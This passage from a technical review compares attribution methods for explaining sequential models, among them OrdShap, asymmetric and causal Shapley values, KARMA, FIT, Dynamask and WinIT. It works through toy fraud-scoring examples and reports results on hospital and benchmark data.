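The reversed history T, L, P shows how this works. With P at position 1, the possible orders are P, L, T and P, T, L. P comes before T in both and has an ordinary Shapley value of 0.4 in each, so its average is 0.4. With P at position 2, the orders are L, P, T, where P gets 0.4, and T, P, L, where it gets 0, so its average is 0.2. At position 3, P always comes after T and gets 0. The calculation for T is the same with the positions reversed.

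| Event | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The ordinary Shapley values for this history were all 0. OrdShap shows that the password change and the transfer both affect the model's score, which would rise if the password change came earlier or the transfer came later.

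OrdShap also distinguishes this model from the second toy model, which ignores the order of P and T. For the second model, OrdShap gives both events 0.4 at every position, so each event has a value score of 0.4 and a position score of 0.

But the matrix is the same for P, L, T as for T, L, P, because the calculation averages over all orders of the same events. An analyst therefore can't use the two summary scores to determine whether this customer's events came in the suspicious order. The analyst can instead check the cells for the positions the events actually had. These are 0.4 for both P and T when the order is P, L, T, and 0 for both when it is T, L, P.

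The value scores add up to the model's average output over all orders minus its output with every event hidden. In the toy model, half the orders score 0.9 and half score 0.1, so the total is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The customer's actual score differs from the all-hidden output by 0.8 for P, L, T and by 0 for T, L, P, so a bank that printed the value scores next to an alert score would be explaining a different number. Hill and colleagues prove that the value scores are the only ones that satisfy a set of rules like those for the Shapley value, adapted to ordered groups, but one of those rules is that the scores add up to this total.

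The OrdShap matrix also can't show whether an event's effect comes from its position in the list or its order relative to another event. Consider a third model with a base score of 0.1. It adds 0.4, 0.2 or 0 for P in first, second or third place, and 0, 0.2 or 0.4 for T in the same places. It never checks whether P precedes T, yet its OrdShap matrix is identical to the one above. The history L, P, T scores 0.9 in the original model and 0.7 in the third. Establishing that P matters because it comes before T requires moving the two events relative to each other and looking at the result of each arrangement separately.

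The position score can also miss effects because it is the slope of a straight line. An event that contributes 0.3 at position 2 and nothing at positions 1 and 3 has a slope of 0, the same as an event whose position doesn't matter.

### What it costs

The exact calculation needs d! · 2^d model runs, which is 48 for three events. Feedzai's median history would need about 1.4 quadrillion runs, even after pruning to 14 parts.

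Hill and colleagues offer two approximations. The sampling version estimates the whole matrix. For each event, it draws L random orders and K random sets, so the number of runs grows with d · K · L. The least-squares version fits the value and position scores of all events at once, much as KernelSHAP does. It needs only about K · L runs but doesn't produce the matrix.

For a model that predicts the length of hospital stays from up to 150 events, KernelSHAP took 0.68 seconds per patient on average. The least-squares version of OrdShap took 27 seconds, and the sampling version took 1,369 seconds, or about 23 minutes. Only the sampling version calculates an event's value at its actual position, which an analyst needs to explain a particular alert. A bank could use it for disputed cases, but probably not for every alert unless it first reduced the history to a few events.

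### Results on synthetic and hospital data

For a test with known answers, Hill and colleagues made 200 random sequences of ten symbols. At position i, symbol A is worth 0.1i² + 2, B is worth 0.1i², C is always worth 2 and D is always worth 0. Three more symbols are worth the negatives of A, B and C. One model outputs the sum of the values, and another passes that sum through a curve that levels off at both ends.

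OrdShap was the only method that separated all seven symbols in both models. In the additive model, an A in first position is worth 2.1, almost the same as a C, so a method that keeps the order fixed gives them nearly equal scores. But over the ten positions, A has an average value of 5.85 and a slope of 1.1, while C has an average of 2 and a slope of 0. The test suits OrdShap because each symbol's value depends only on its own position. It doesn't include a rule about one symbol preceding another, for which the matrix is ambiguous.

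The hospital experiments used transformers trained on two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The input was the sequence of tests, drugs and infusions from a patient's first 12 hours, and the models predicted death or a stay of at least three days. To check the position scores, the researchers moved the highest-ranked events to the start or end of the sequence, depending on the sign of the score, and recorded the model's probability for the class it had originally predicted. They repeated this with more and more events and summarized the results as an area under the curve, averaged over 200 patients. They did the same with sentences in film reviews.

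| Model | OrdShap position score | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The comparison with other methods means little, because those methods aren't meant to show in which direction an event should move. The more useful comparison, with random scores, shows that the position scores predict how the model reacts to a change of order, strongly on eICU but only slightly on MIMIC-III deaths. As one would hope from a method that measures order, OrdShap had almost no advantage on film reviews, where the model's output hardly depends on sentence order.

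The evidence for the value scores is weaker. The researchers kept only the top-ranked events, shuffled them and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap ranked first on all five models, but on eICU length of stay it scored 0.913 against 0.906 for the next best method, with a standard error of 0.010 for each. The shuffling also favours a method that averages over orders, as OrdShap does.

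For one patient, KernelSHAP gave a large attribution to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of it to the test's position, because this routine test indicated a longer stay when it came late in the sequence. Similarly, a login in a bank history is harmless in itself but could raise a fraud score when it follows a password change.

### Histories that could never occur

Many of the orders that OrdShap averages over are impossible. A shuffled bank history can contain a refund before the purchase, a loan repayment before the loan, or a transfer of money that has not yet arrived. For long histories, almost all of the OrdShap average comes from impossible sequences like these. They are less realistic than the inputs that deletion creates, because deleting one event from a history of 160 leaves the other 159 in their original order, while a random shuffle destroys nearly all of the original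 structure.

Testing a model on shuffled histories is defensible when the goal is to find out whether the network uses position at all, because the method explains the model and the model does respond to these inputs. It doesn't help an analyst who wants to know whether an alert would have occurred if the customer had changed the password after the transfer.

Hill and colleagues make two provisions for data with more structure. The events of one hospital visit, for example, may have no meaningful order among themselves. The user can then assign them to a group, and OrdShap gives one score per group position in place of one per event position. For irregular gaps, the positions can be the times of the groups, such as 1, 3 and 9, so that a move from the first group to the last counts as a larger change than a move to the second. A bank could treat each online session as a group. (The published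 formula adds up the results for all places within a group, so the user has to divide by the size of the group to get the average that the researchers describe.)

Both provisions still allow impossible orders. The calculation goes through every order of all events, so a repayment can move to a session before the loan. The user could restrict the calculation to orders that the bank's rules allow, but then events would not appear equally often at every position, and the proof that the value scores are unique would no longer apply.

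Swapping two events at a time is a milder test that a bank could run first. In the toy history P, L, T, swapping P and T lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, while swapping either of them with L changes nothing. In the third model, whose OrdShap matrix was identical, swapping P or T with L lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so the swaps distinguish the two models. If the bank swaps only the few events that already have high attributions, and only where the resulting history could be real, it needs perhaps a dozen runs.

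## Three small models: when one value predicts the next

Swapping two events can show whether a model's prediction depends on their order, but the events in a real history also predict one another. An account's balance today is mostly yesterday's balance plus or minus a few payments. This dependence of a value on earlier values in the same series is called *autocorrelation*. It makes credit hard to assign, because if a model uses only today's balance, it is unclear whether yesterday's balance, which largely determined today's, should get any credit.

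*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines autocorrelation, where one value predicts the next, using three models small enough to work through by hand. The paper concludes that standard attribution methods confuse direct and indirect effects when values are autocorrelated, but its results support a narrower conclusion.

### The models f₁, f₂ and f₃

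Each model reads two values of one series, x₁ and then x₂, and forecasts the next. In the first setting, the later value depends on the earlier one plus random noise ε:

x₂ = δx₁ + ε

Two models forecast from these values:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

The model f₁ never uses x₁, but a high x₁ still tends to go with a high forecast because it tends to produce a high x₂. This effect is *mediated*, meaning it passes through another input. In f₂, x₁ also has a direct effect.

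In the second setting there is no noise, so x₂ always equals δx₁. The third model is

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for all real data, so f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁. The two differ only on unrealistic inputs that break the link between x₁ and x₂.

The paper sets two conditions for a good method. It should give the same attributions to two models that agree on all real data, and it should give zero to any input that adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. By these conditions, x₁ should get zero under f₁ and f₃ but not under f₂. The paper reports these average scores for x₁:

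| Method | f₁ (should be zero) | f₂ (should not be zero) | f₃ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

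ShapTime is another adaptation of Shapley values to time series, and TS-MULE is a version of LIME for them.

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods distinguish f₁ from f₂ and fail only on f₃. The slope with respect to x₁ is γ in f₂ and −γδ in f₃, so the plain gradient's scores imply that γ and δ both have an absolute value of 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, which would average 0.8 if x₁ follows a standard normal distribution. KernelSHAP's scores are almost the same as those of integrated gradients. These methods apparently measure the coefficient of x₁ in the model's formula, which autocorrelation doesn't affect.

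This contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which holds that SHAP gives x₁ a non-zero value in a model like f₁. The longer proof in the appendix concerns a different quantity, the average distance between the expected forecast given x₁ alone and the overall average forecast:

Φ₁ = E | E[f | x₁] − E[f] |

This quantity is above zero for f₁, and it is the same for f₁ and f₂ if γ = −2βδ. But KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP give scores of 0.00, so they don't compute it.

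TS-MULE fails on f₁ because of a score of 0.01, but the same score counts as a success for Dynamask on f₂, where x₁ should get some credit. The paper uses a threshold of exactly zero, and a threshold of 0.05 would reverse both results. ShapTime clearly fails with a score of 1.27, but the paper doesn't report a run with δ = 0, which would show whether autocorrelation causes the failure. The paper rates Dynamask and two other methods tested on hospital data, FIT and WinIT, as closest to meeting its conditions.

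For f₃, the conditions require x₂ to get zero as well, because x₁ determines x₂ exactly, so x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known. A method that met both conditions would give neither input any credit, even though the forecast depends on them. Nubank's deletion method has a similar problem when either of two events is enough for a high score.

### One score of 9, divided three ways

Shapley values can treat autocorrelation differently depending on the method used to fill in missing values. Take f₁ with β = 1 and δ = 0.8, and suppose x₁ is a customer's loss of income in March and x₂ is the overdraft in April. Both are measured in hundreds of euros above the average, so their means are zero. This customer lost €1,000 more than average and has an overdraft €900 above average, so x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 9. The model uses only the overdraft and returns a risk score of 9.

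*Marginal* Shapley values fill in a missing input without regard to the inputs present, as KernelSHAP does by default, while *conditional* ones take the inputs present into account. After a loss of 10, the usual overdraft is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The expected score is therefore:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lost income only | 0 | 8 |
| Overdraft only | 9 | 9 |
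| Both | 9 | 9 |

Averaged over the two orders of adding the inputs, the marginal values are

φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(9 − 9) = 0

φ₂ = ½(9 − 0) + ½(9 − 0) = 9

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(8 − 0) + ½(9 − 9) = 4

φ₂ = ½(9 − 0) + ½(9 − 8) = 5

*Asymmetric* Shapley values that respect time use only the order in which the events happened. The lost income comes first and gets 8 − 0 = 8, and the overdraft gets the remaining 9 − 8 = 1.

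| Shapley values | Lost income | Overdraft | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 9 | Which recorded values did the model's formula use? |
| Conditional | 4 | 5 | How much does each value reveal about the score, on average over both orders of learning them? |
| Asymmetric, in time order | 8 | 1 | How much did the expected score change as each event happened? |

All three add up to 9, so you can't tell from the total which one a bank has computed. A validator who wants to know whether the model uses income needs the marginal values. The asymmetric values suit an adviser who wants to know when the customer's trouble began, because they show that most of the overdraft was predictable from the lost income.

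A second customer has the same overdraft but an average income, so x₁ = 0. Both customers get a score of 9 and marginal values of 0 and 9. The asymmetric values are 8 and 1 for the first customer but 0 and 9 for the second, because the second customer's income did not predict the overdraft.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give a real example in which a model of bicycle rentals in Washington predicted 6,117 rentals for an October day and 6,241 for a December day, both at about 13 °C. The marginal values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and Heskes and colleagues argue that people judge a cause against what is normal in its context.

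### Asymmetric Shapley values and a test on brain signals

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop one of the four rules that define the Shapley value, the rule that interchangeable parts get equal shares. If one input fully determines another, they argue, a user may want to give all the credit to the cause and none to its effect. Their formula gives each order π of adding the parts a weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1:

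φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [ v(parts up to and including i) − v(parts before i) ]

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, the user gives weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. If time fixes the whole order, only one order remains, and the value of event t is

φₜ = v(first t events) − v(first t − 1 events)

This takes far fewer combinations, only 140 for a history of 139 events, which is about the median length at Feedzai. But each combination requires a realistic estimate of how the rest of the history would usually continue. Banks that have trained transformers to predict the next transaction may already have a model that can generate these continuations. With 100 continuations for each combination, one explanation would take about 14,000 runs of the scoring model, less than half the number TimeSHAP can need.

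Frye and colleagues tested the idea on one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. An LSTM classified whether the patient was having a seizure with 98.3% accuracy. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so a seizure was either present for the whole recording or absent. The ordinary Shapley values differed by less than a factor of 10 across the recording, while the asymmetric values fell to about a hundredth of their initial size after 25 steps. This means that steps 26 to 178 added little information beyond the first 25.

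To check this reading, the researchers trained separate models on only the first t steps, for each t. Their accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. This supports using the values to measure how early the answer becomes predictable, but it doesn't show that the original LSTM relied mainly on the first 25 steps. An analyst could misread a fraud alert in the same way. If several events each reveal the fraud, the earliest would get most of the credit even if the model used them all.

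The comparison with ordinary Shapley values also changes both the ordering and the filling method, because Frye and colleagues computed the ordinary values with marginal filling and the asymmetric ones with conditional filling. The time order probably accounts for most of the difference, but its exact share is unknown without conditional values that use all orders.

The order can also put effects before causes. Frye and colleagues use this order to look for discrimination in synthetic university admissions. They put the applicant's choice of department before gender and check whether gender still contributes to the prediction. It contributed nothing in data where men and women differed only in where they applied, but it did contribute when hidden referrals favoured men. A bank could similarly put payment behaviour before age, provided it accepts payment behaviour as a fair basis for the score.

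### What happens if the earlier event is not a cause

Conditional and asymmetric values use the fact that overdrafts tend to follow lost income, but they don't establish why. If an illness causes both, replacing the lost income would not prevent the overdraft.

The *causal* Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are meant to handle this case. They replace the question "what overdraft do customers with this loss of income usually have?" with "what overdraft would follow if someone imposed this loss of income on a customer?" If income affects overdrafts, the answer is 8. If illness causes both, imposing a loss of income changes nothing else and the answer is 0. The resulting values for lost income and overdraft are:

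| Shapley values | Lost income causes the overdraft | Illness causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 9 | 0 and 9 |
| Conditional | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Asymmetric, in time order | 8 and 1 | 8 and 1 |
| Causal | 4 and 5 | 0 and 9 |
| Causal, in time order | 8 and 1 | 0 and 9 |

Only the causal values change when the cause does. A user of asymmetric values who suspected a common cause could weight both orders equally, but would get 4 and 5, which still credits the lost income. A bank that takes the order from the timestamps gets 8 and 1 in both cases.

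Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. Here, the lost income's share is entirely indirect because the model never uses income. Showing customers the two parts separately would keep them from concluding that the bank had scored the loss of income itself.

Their main objection to asymmetric values is instability. Consider two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns 1 if they differ. When it returns 1, each input has a Shapley value of 0.25. Now suppose the user declares that the first input causes the second, with a causal strength of zero. The data and the model haven't changed, and the marginal, conditional and causal values all stay at 0.25. But the asymmetric values change to 0 and 0.5, because knowing the first input alone doesn't change the expected output.

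The jump comes from the interaction between the inputs. In f₁, which has no interaction, every method gives 0 and 9 when δ is set to zero. But fraud patterns are often interactions. In the toy model with a password change, a login and a transfer, if we use only the time order and delete absent events, the password change gets 0 and the transfer gets all 0.8. Filling in realistic continuations would give the password change some credit, but only to the extent that it makes a later transfer more likely. An analyst could therefore overlook the event that made the transfer suspicious. Heskes and colleagues accept that a time order can be a good reason to use asymmetric values, provided it reflects a causal order, which the time order of two unrelated card payments does not.

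### When the outcome causes the events

In credit scoring, events such as lost income come before the default and help cause it. In fraud detection, the outcome often comes first and causes the events, as when a criminal takes over an account and then changes the password and makes transfers.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that asymmetric values treat these two situations differently. If lost income leads to an overdraft and the overdraft leads to default, the lost income comes first and gets credit. If a takeover leads to a password change and the password change triggers a confirmation message, the message comes last and gets zero, because it adds nothing once the password change is known. On its own, though, the message would be evidence of fraud, just as lost income would be evidence of a coming default. The analysis assumes a perfect model, so that the model's output can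 stand in for the true outcome.

This seems a minor problem for a single fraud alert, since an analyst gains little from seeing the same evidence twice. It matters more if a bank compares the attributions of its credit and fraud models, because a zero can mean something different in each.

A second criticism is that both ordinary and causal Shapley values can make a feature seem to affect an outcome when it doesn't. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. In their simulation, diabetes raises the reading by 40 and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. With a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is above 99% for a patient who ate no carbohydrates but only about 4% for one who ate 60 grams. Both kinds of Shapley value are therefore negative for a large breakfast, as if it protected against diabetes, although it is only another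 possible explanation for the high reading.

Their own method, cc-Shapley, measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention. It gives breakfast a value of zero. In a bank's data, a hotel booking could be like breakfast if it explains a series of foreign payments that would otherwise look like fraud. The booking doesn't prevent fraud, so zero is correct if the question is what causes fraud. But if the booking lowers the model's score, an analyst who asks why the score is low needs the negative value.

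The method would also be hard to use on payment histories. It needs a known causal graph and two fitted models for each feature in each context, and Martin and Haufe tested it only on static data. Its values don't generally add up to the difference they should explain.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

These methods give different results partly because they are designed for different aims. These aims are usually called "true to the model" and "true to the data", terms from work by Chen and colleagues that *TempShap* cites.

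Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum developed the argument for the model side, which distinguishes a real-world quantity from the number entered into the computer. Changing a customer's income may change the overdraft, but changing the income field in a model's input leaves the overdraft field as it was. Finding out what the algorithm does therefore requires varying each field independently, as marginal values do. They give x₁ zero under f₁, which is correct if the model never uses x₁, while conditional values give it 4. Conditional values could also give a false alarm to a validator checking whether a model uses age, if age merely correlates with a field that the model does use.

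Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), whose software package *shapr* computes all of these kinds of Shapley values, favor conditional values. They argue that a model's output for unrealistic inputs has little practical relevance. Frye and colleagues found, for example, that filling in missing census fields independently could produce a husband who had never married. According to Jullum and colleagues, marginal values remain popular because they are much simpler to compute and software for them is easy to find.

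The model f₃ is the best example for the data side. Let β = γ = 1 and δ = 0.8, and take a customer with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 8. Both f₁ and f₃ return 8.

| Model | Marginal values for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| f₃ | −8 and 16 | 4 and 4 |

The two models would give every real customer the same score, yet the marginal values make it look as if lost income lowered the risk under f₃. A customer who received this explanation would have good reason to be confused.

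The model side can reply that real data may change. If a new customer has x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12, f₁ returns 12 and f₃ returns 16, because f₃ adds a penalty when the overdraft is larger than the lost income explains. Fraud often breaks the usual relationships between events, so a validator needs to know about that penalty before such a case arrives. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes a check for real data that supports this reply. If an explanation gives an input no direct link to the forecast, changing that input alone should not change the forecast. Under f₃, raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed lowers the forecast by 0.8.

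Neither kind of Shapley value meets both of the paper's conditions. Marginal values give different explanations for f₁ and f₃, and conditional values give x₁ credit under f₁. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for Shapley explanations of data that vary in space and time, treats the two as answers to different questions, which seems right. For fraud alerts and model validation, there is a stronger case for marginal values, which describe the model. Conditional values, which also reflect patterns in the data, are closer to what a borrower is asking when they want to know how a bad year led to a refusal, but a bank should make causal statements only where it knows the causes.

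Grouping dependent inputs reduces the disagreement. If lost income and the overdraft are grouped, every method gives the group 9. But the explanation then no longer shows which of the two the model used. *MotionBench-XAI* also cautions that grouping alone doesn't make the filled-in values fit the rest of the data.

### K-order Markov explanations

*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) takes a different approach, describing how the model's forecasts depend on recent history as a whole. Its method, KARMA, approximates the model by a K-order Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the last K states. The code is in the same GitHub account as the code for the paper on f₁, f₂ and f₃.

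1. Divide the values of each variable into two to five ranges.
2. Keep the last K time steps of each input, replace everything earlier with a fixed baseline, and record the average change in the forecast. Choose the smallest K for which this change stays below a tolerance ε, using the baseline that works best.
3. Give all earlier time steps an attribution of zero.
4. Estimate a table that shows, for each recent history of K steps, how probable each range of the model's forecast is.
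5. Use the table to work out which variables matter, at what delay, which histories lead to unusual forecasts, what happens when one value is fixed, and where the data are too sparse to trust the result.

A model that forecasts air pollution in Beijing reads 24 hours of data, but the last four hours were enough to approximate its forecasts. Replacing the other 20 hours changed the forecasts by 0.046 on average, just under the tolerance of 0.049.

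The certificate Tunyi describes for the zeros at earlier steps covers only an average over histories. Suppose an old password change raises a fraud score by 0.8 in one history out of 100 and has no effect in the others. The average change is 0.008, so KARMA would ignore the password change even in the one history where that change determines the alert. TimeSHAP at least prunes each history separately.

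On five synthetic linear models with known coefficients, Tunyi compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match. KARMA scored 0.77 to 0.94 and TimeSHAP 0.64 to 0.94. They tied on the two smallest models, and KARMA scored higher on the other three. Tunyi left out integrated gradients, a much simpler method, because it would recover the coefficients exactly. It would therefore have come first. On real data, KARMA had a clear lead in one of nine tests, with 0.71 against 0.49 for the next best method, and scored below integrated gradients in several others. On exchange rates, the only financial data, no method scored above 0.06, probably because the data contained little for the models to learn.

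KARMA also doesn't fully avoid the problem of f₃. It measures a value's importance by moving that value to other ranges while keeping the rest of the history fixed, which can produce a history that never occurs.

The full table is too large to build for payments. With 15 fields, two ranges per field and a memory of ten events, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁴⁵. Tunyi reduces the work by using only histories that occur in the data, but few customers share the same last ten payments, and merchant codes have no natural ranges. Searching for K is much more practical. A bank could replace everything before the last K events in each history and compare the scores. This takes two model runs per customer for each K and baseline, and it doesn't require known outcomes. If the bank also recorded the largest changes, it would find the rare histories in which an old event decides the score.

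## Hospital monitoring: methods that ask what each new reading changed

Dynamask, FIT and WinIT, which came closest to meeting the conditions in the study of f₁, f₂ and f₃, all come from research on intensive care. In intensive care, a model can update a patient's risk of death with every new reading, much as a bank updates a fraud score with every payment. Most of this research uses MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Researchers usually turn each stay into a grid of 48 hours by about 30 measurements and fill gaps with the last known value.

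### FIT: dividing up the change in a prediction

When new readings arrive, the predicted risk changes. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, measure how much of that change each reading explains. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities p and q it is

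KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Let p_new be the prediction with all the new readings, p_old the prediction just before they arrived, and p_S the prediction if the model knew the past and only the new readings in a set S. The importance of S is

I(S) = KL(p_new, p_old) − KL(p_new, p_S)

This is the total shift minus the part that S leaves unexplained. Suppose a payment raises a fraud score from 0.1 to 0.9, a total shift of 1.76. If the amount alone would have raised the score to 0.7, only 0.12 remains unexplained, and the amount gets 1.64. If the merchant alone would have lowered the score to 0.05, the merchant gets −0.62, because knowing only the merchant moves the estimate further from its final value. The divergence doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 also gives a total of 1.76.

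Estimating p_S takes three steps:

1. Train a generator, a second network that predicts the distribution of the next readings from past ones. This requires no outcomes.
2. Keep the actual readings in S and draw the other new readings from the generator, given the past and the readings in S.
3. Run the model on each completed history and average the outputs.

FIT adds a reading to the past, while occlusion removes one from the full input, so they make opposite errors. If the model's score rises only when both the amount and the device are unusual, FIT gives each of them little credit on its own. If either is enough to raise the score, both get nearly full credit. A user can also apply FIT to the two as one set, which reveals the combination. But the generator fills in the other values to fit the readings in S, so a feature the model never uses can get credit for predicting one it does use,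 as with conditional Shapley values.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated series with known answers. In the simplest test, the label changed at the first spike in one of three features. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.866, but occlusion with replacement values drawn from the data scored higher, at 0.932. In a harder test, a hidden state determined which feature affected the label. Only the relevant feature at the moment of a state change counted as correct, a definition that suits a method that measures change, as FIT does. FIT scored 0.171 and the next best method 0.041.

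On MIMIC-III, the researchers replaced each patient's 50 top-ranked readings with the preceding values. The mortality model's AUC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. They had selected patients whose risk changed sharply, which also suits FIT. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, FIT's ranking lowered the AUC by 0.050, less than several simpler methods did.

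### Dynamask: hiding whatever the prediction doesn't need

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, look for the smallest set of cells that preserves the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives every feature i at every time t a mask value m between 0 and 1. It then mixes the actual value with an average of the same feature at nearby times:

x̃ₜ,ᵢ = mₜ,ᵢ · xₜ,ᵢ + (1 − mₜ,ᵢ) · μₜ,ᵢ

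where μₜ,ᵢ is the average from W steps before t to W steps after it. One alternative averages only past values, and another blurs the series more strongly as m falls. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a share a of the cells to highlight.
2. Run the model on the mixed series and measure the difference from the original prediction.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to reduce that difference, with a penalty if the mask departs from a share a of ones and zeros elsewhere. A further optional penalty discourages jumps in the mask over time.
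4. Repeat for other values of a and keep the smallest one that preserves the prediction within a set tolerance.

In the first experiment, the model summed the squares of a few known cells in a 50-by-50 grid. Dynamask and four other methods had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00, averaged over cut-offs on the attribution scale. Dynamask's average recall was 0.58 when few features mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, while the other methods scored 0.14 to 0.16. This gap probably comes mostly from Dynamask's tendency to produce attributions near 0 and 1, because recall averaged over all cut-offs is just the average scaled attribution of the relevant cells. A method that correctly gives small squares small attributions gets a low value even if it ranks every relevant cell above every irrelevant one.

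Crabbé and van der Schaar also reran the hidden-state test but counted the relevant feature at every time step as correct. FIT now did worse than Dynamask. Enguehard (2023) later repeated the test in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* and found that some results differed because of problems in Dynamask's original code. The table shows average precision and recall.

| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard |
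|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Learned perturbations | – | 0.89 / 0.78 |

Integrated gradients went from much lower precision than Dynamask to much higher. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports a third run of this test, in which Dynamask scored only 0.34 and 0.51, and Enguehard's own method scored 0.56 and 0.01. Because the results vary this much with code and settings, a bank shouldn't choose a method from one published table.

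### Learning the replacement values

The last row of the table is Enguehard's own method. He argues that Dynamask's use of nearby values as replacements works poorly when a series repeats over longer periods. If a series has a regular spike, averaging it with its neighbours flattens it and changes the prediction, so an ordinary spike looks important. Another spike would be a better replacement. The same applies to a monthly salary, which has little in common with the payments around it.

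He therefore replaces the average μ with the output of a network N that reads the whole series, and trains it together with the mask:

minimise λ₁ · Σ|m| + λ₂ · Σ|N(x)| + L(f(x), f(x̃))

The first term favours masking as much as possible, and the last measures how far the prediction moves. Without the middle term, the network could copy the input, so the mask could be zero everywhere without affecting the prediction, and nothing would seem important. The results depend heavily on the settings. With λ₂ = 1, raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 lowered recall in the hidden-state test from 0.75 to 0.16.

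On MIMIC-III, Enguehard replaced the fifth of cells ranked most important with zero, the overall average in these data, and measured the change in predictions by cross-entropy. His method reached 0.318 and Dynamask 0.106. But a version that learned only the mask and always replaced cells with zero reached 0.305, so most of the advantage over Dynamask did not require learned replacements. Enguehard suggests that many measurements barely change during a stay, so a patient's own average still contains most of the information that masking should remove. The test also replaced cells with zero, which favours a mask trained that way.

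The best version, at 0.344, used a network that reads only past values. It showed that late readings mattered most, and masking the last 12 hours turned every positive prediction negative. As Enguehard notes, the mask can't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) adds that learned replacements may not resemble real data. Its method trains them to resemble real samples of a contrasting kind while staying within the range of the data.

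### WinIT: effects that appear later

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction made at the same time. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extend this to later predictions with a method called WinIT. Removing one old reading may change little, because later readings of the same feature contain much the same information. WinIT therefore removes a whole stretch and compares it with a stretch that starts one step later:

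I(a, b) = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b)

Here i(a to b) is the absolute change in the prediction at time b when a generator replaces the feature's values from a to b, using only data from before a. When a = b, the second term is zero. A reading's final score is the average of I(a, b) over a window of predictions from time a onward.

Suppose a spike at step 5 raises the prediction at step 7 by 0.8. Replacing steps 5 to 7 changes the prediction by 0.8, and replacing steps 6 to 7 changes nothing, so step 5 gets the difference, 0.8. Replacing steps 4 to 7 also changes the prediction by 0.8, so step 4 gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Step 6 also gets 0.

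If WinIT replaces all features together, it closely resembles the asymmetric Shapley value in time order and, like that value, tends to credit the earliest of several events that reveal the same fraud.

Leung and colleagues repeated the spike test and added a version in which the label changed two steps after the spike. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | Hidden state |
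|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

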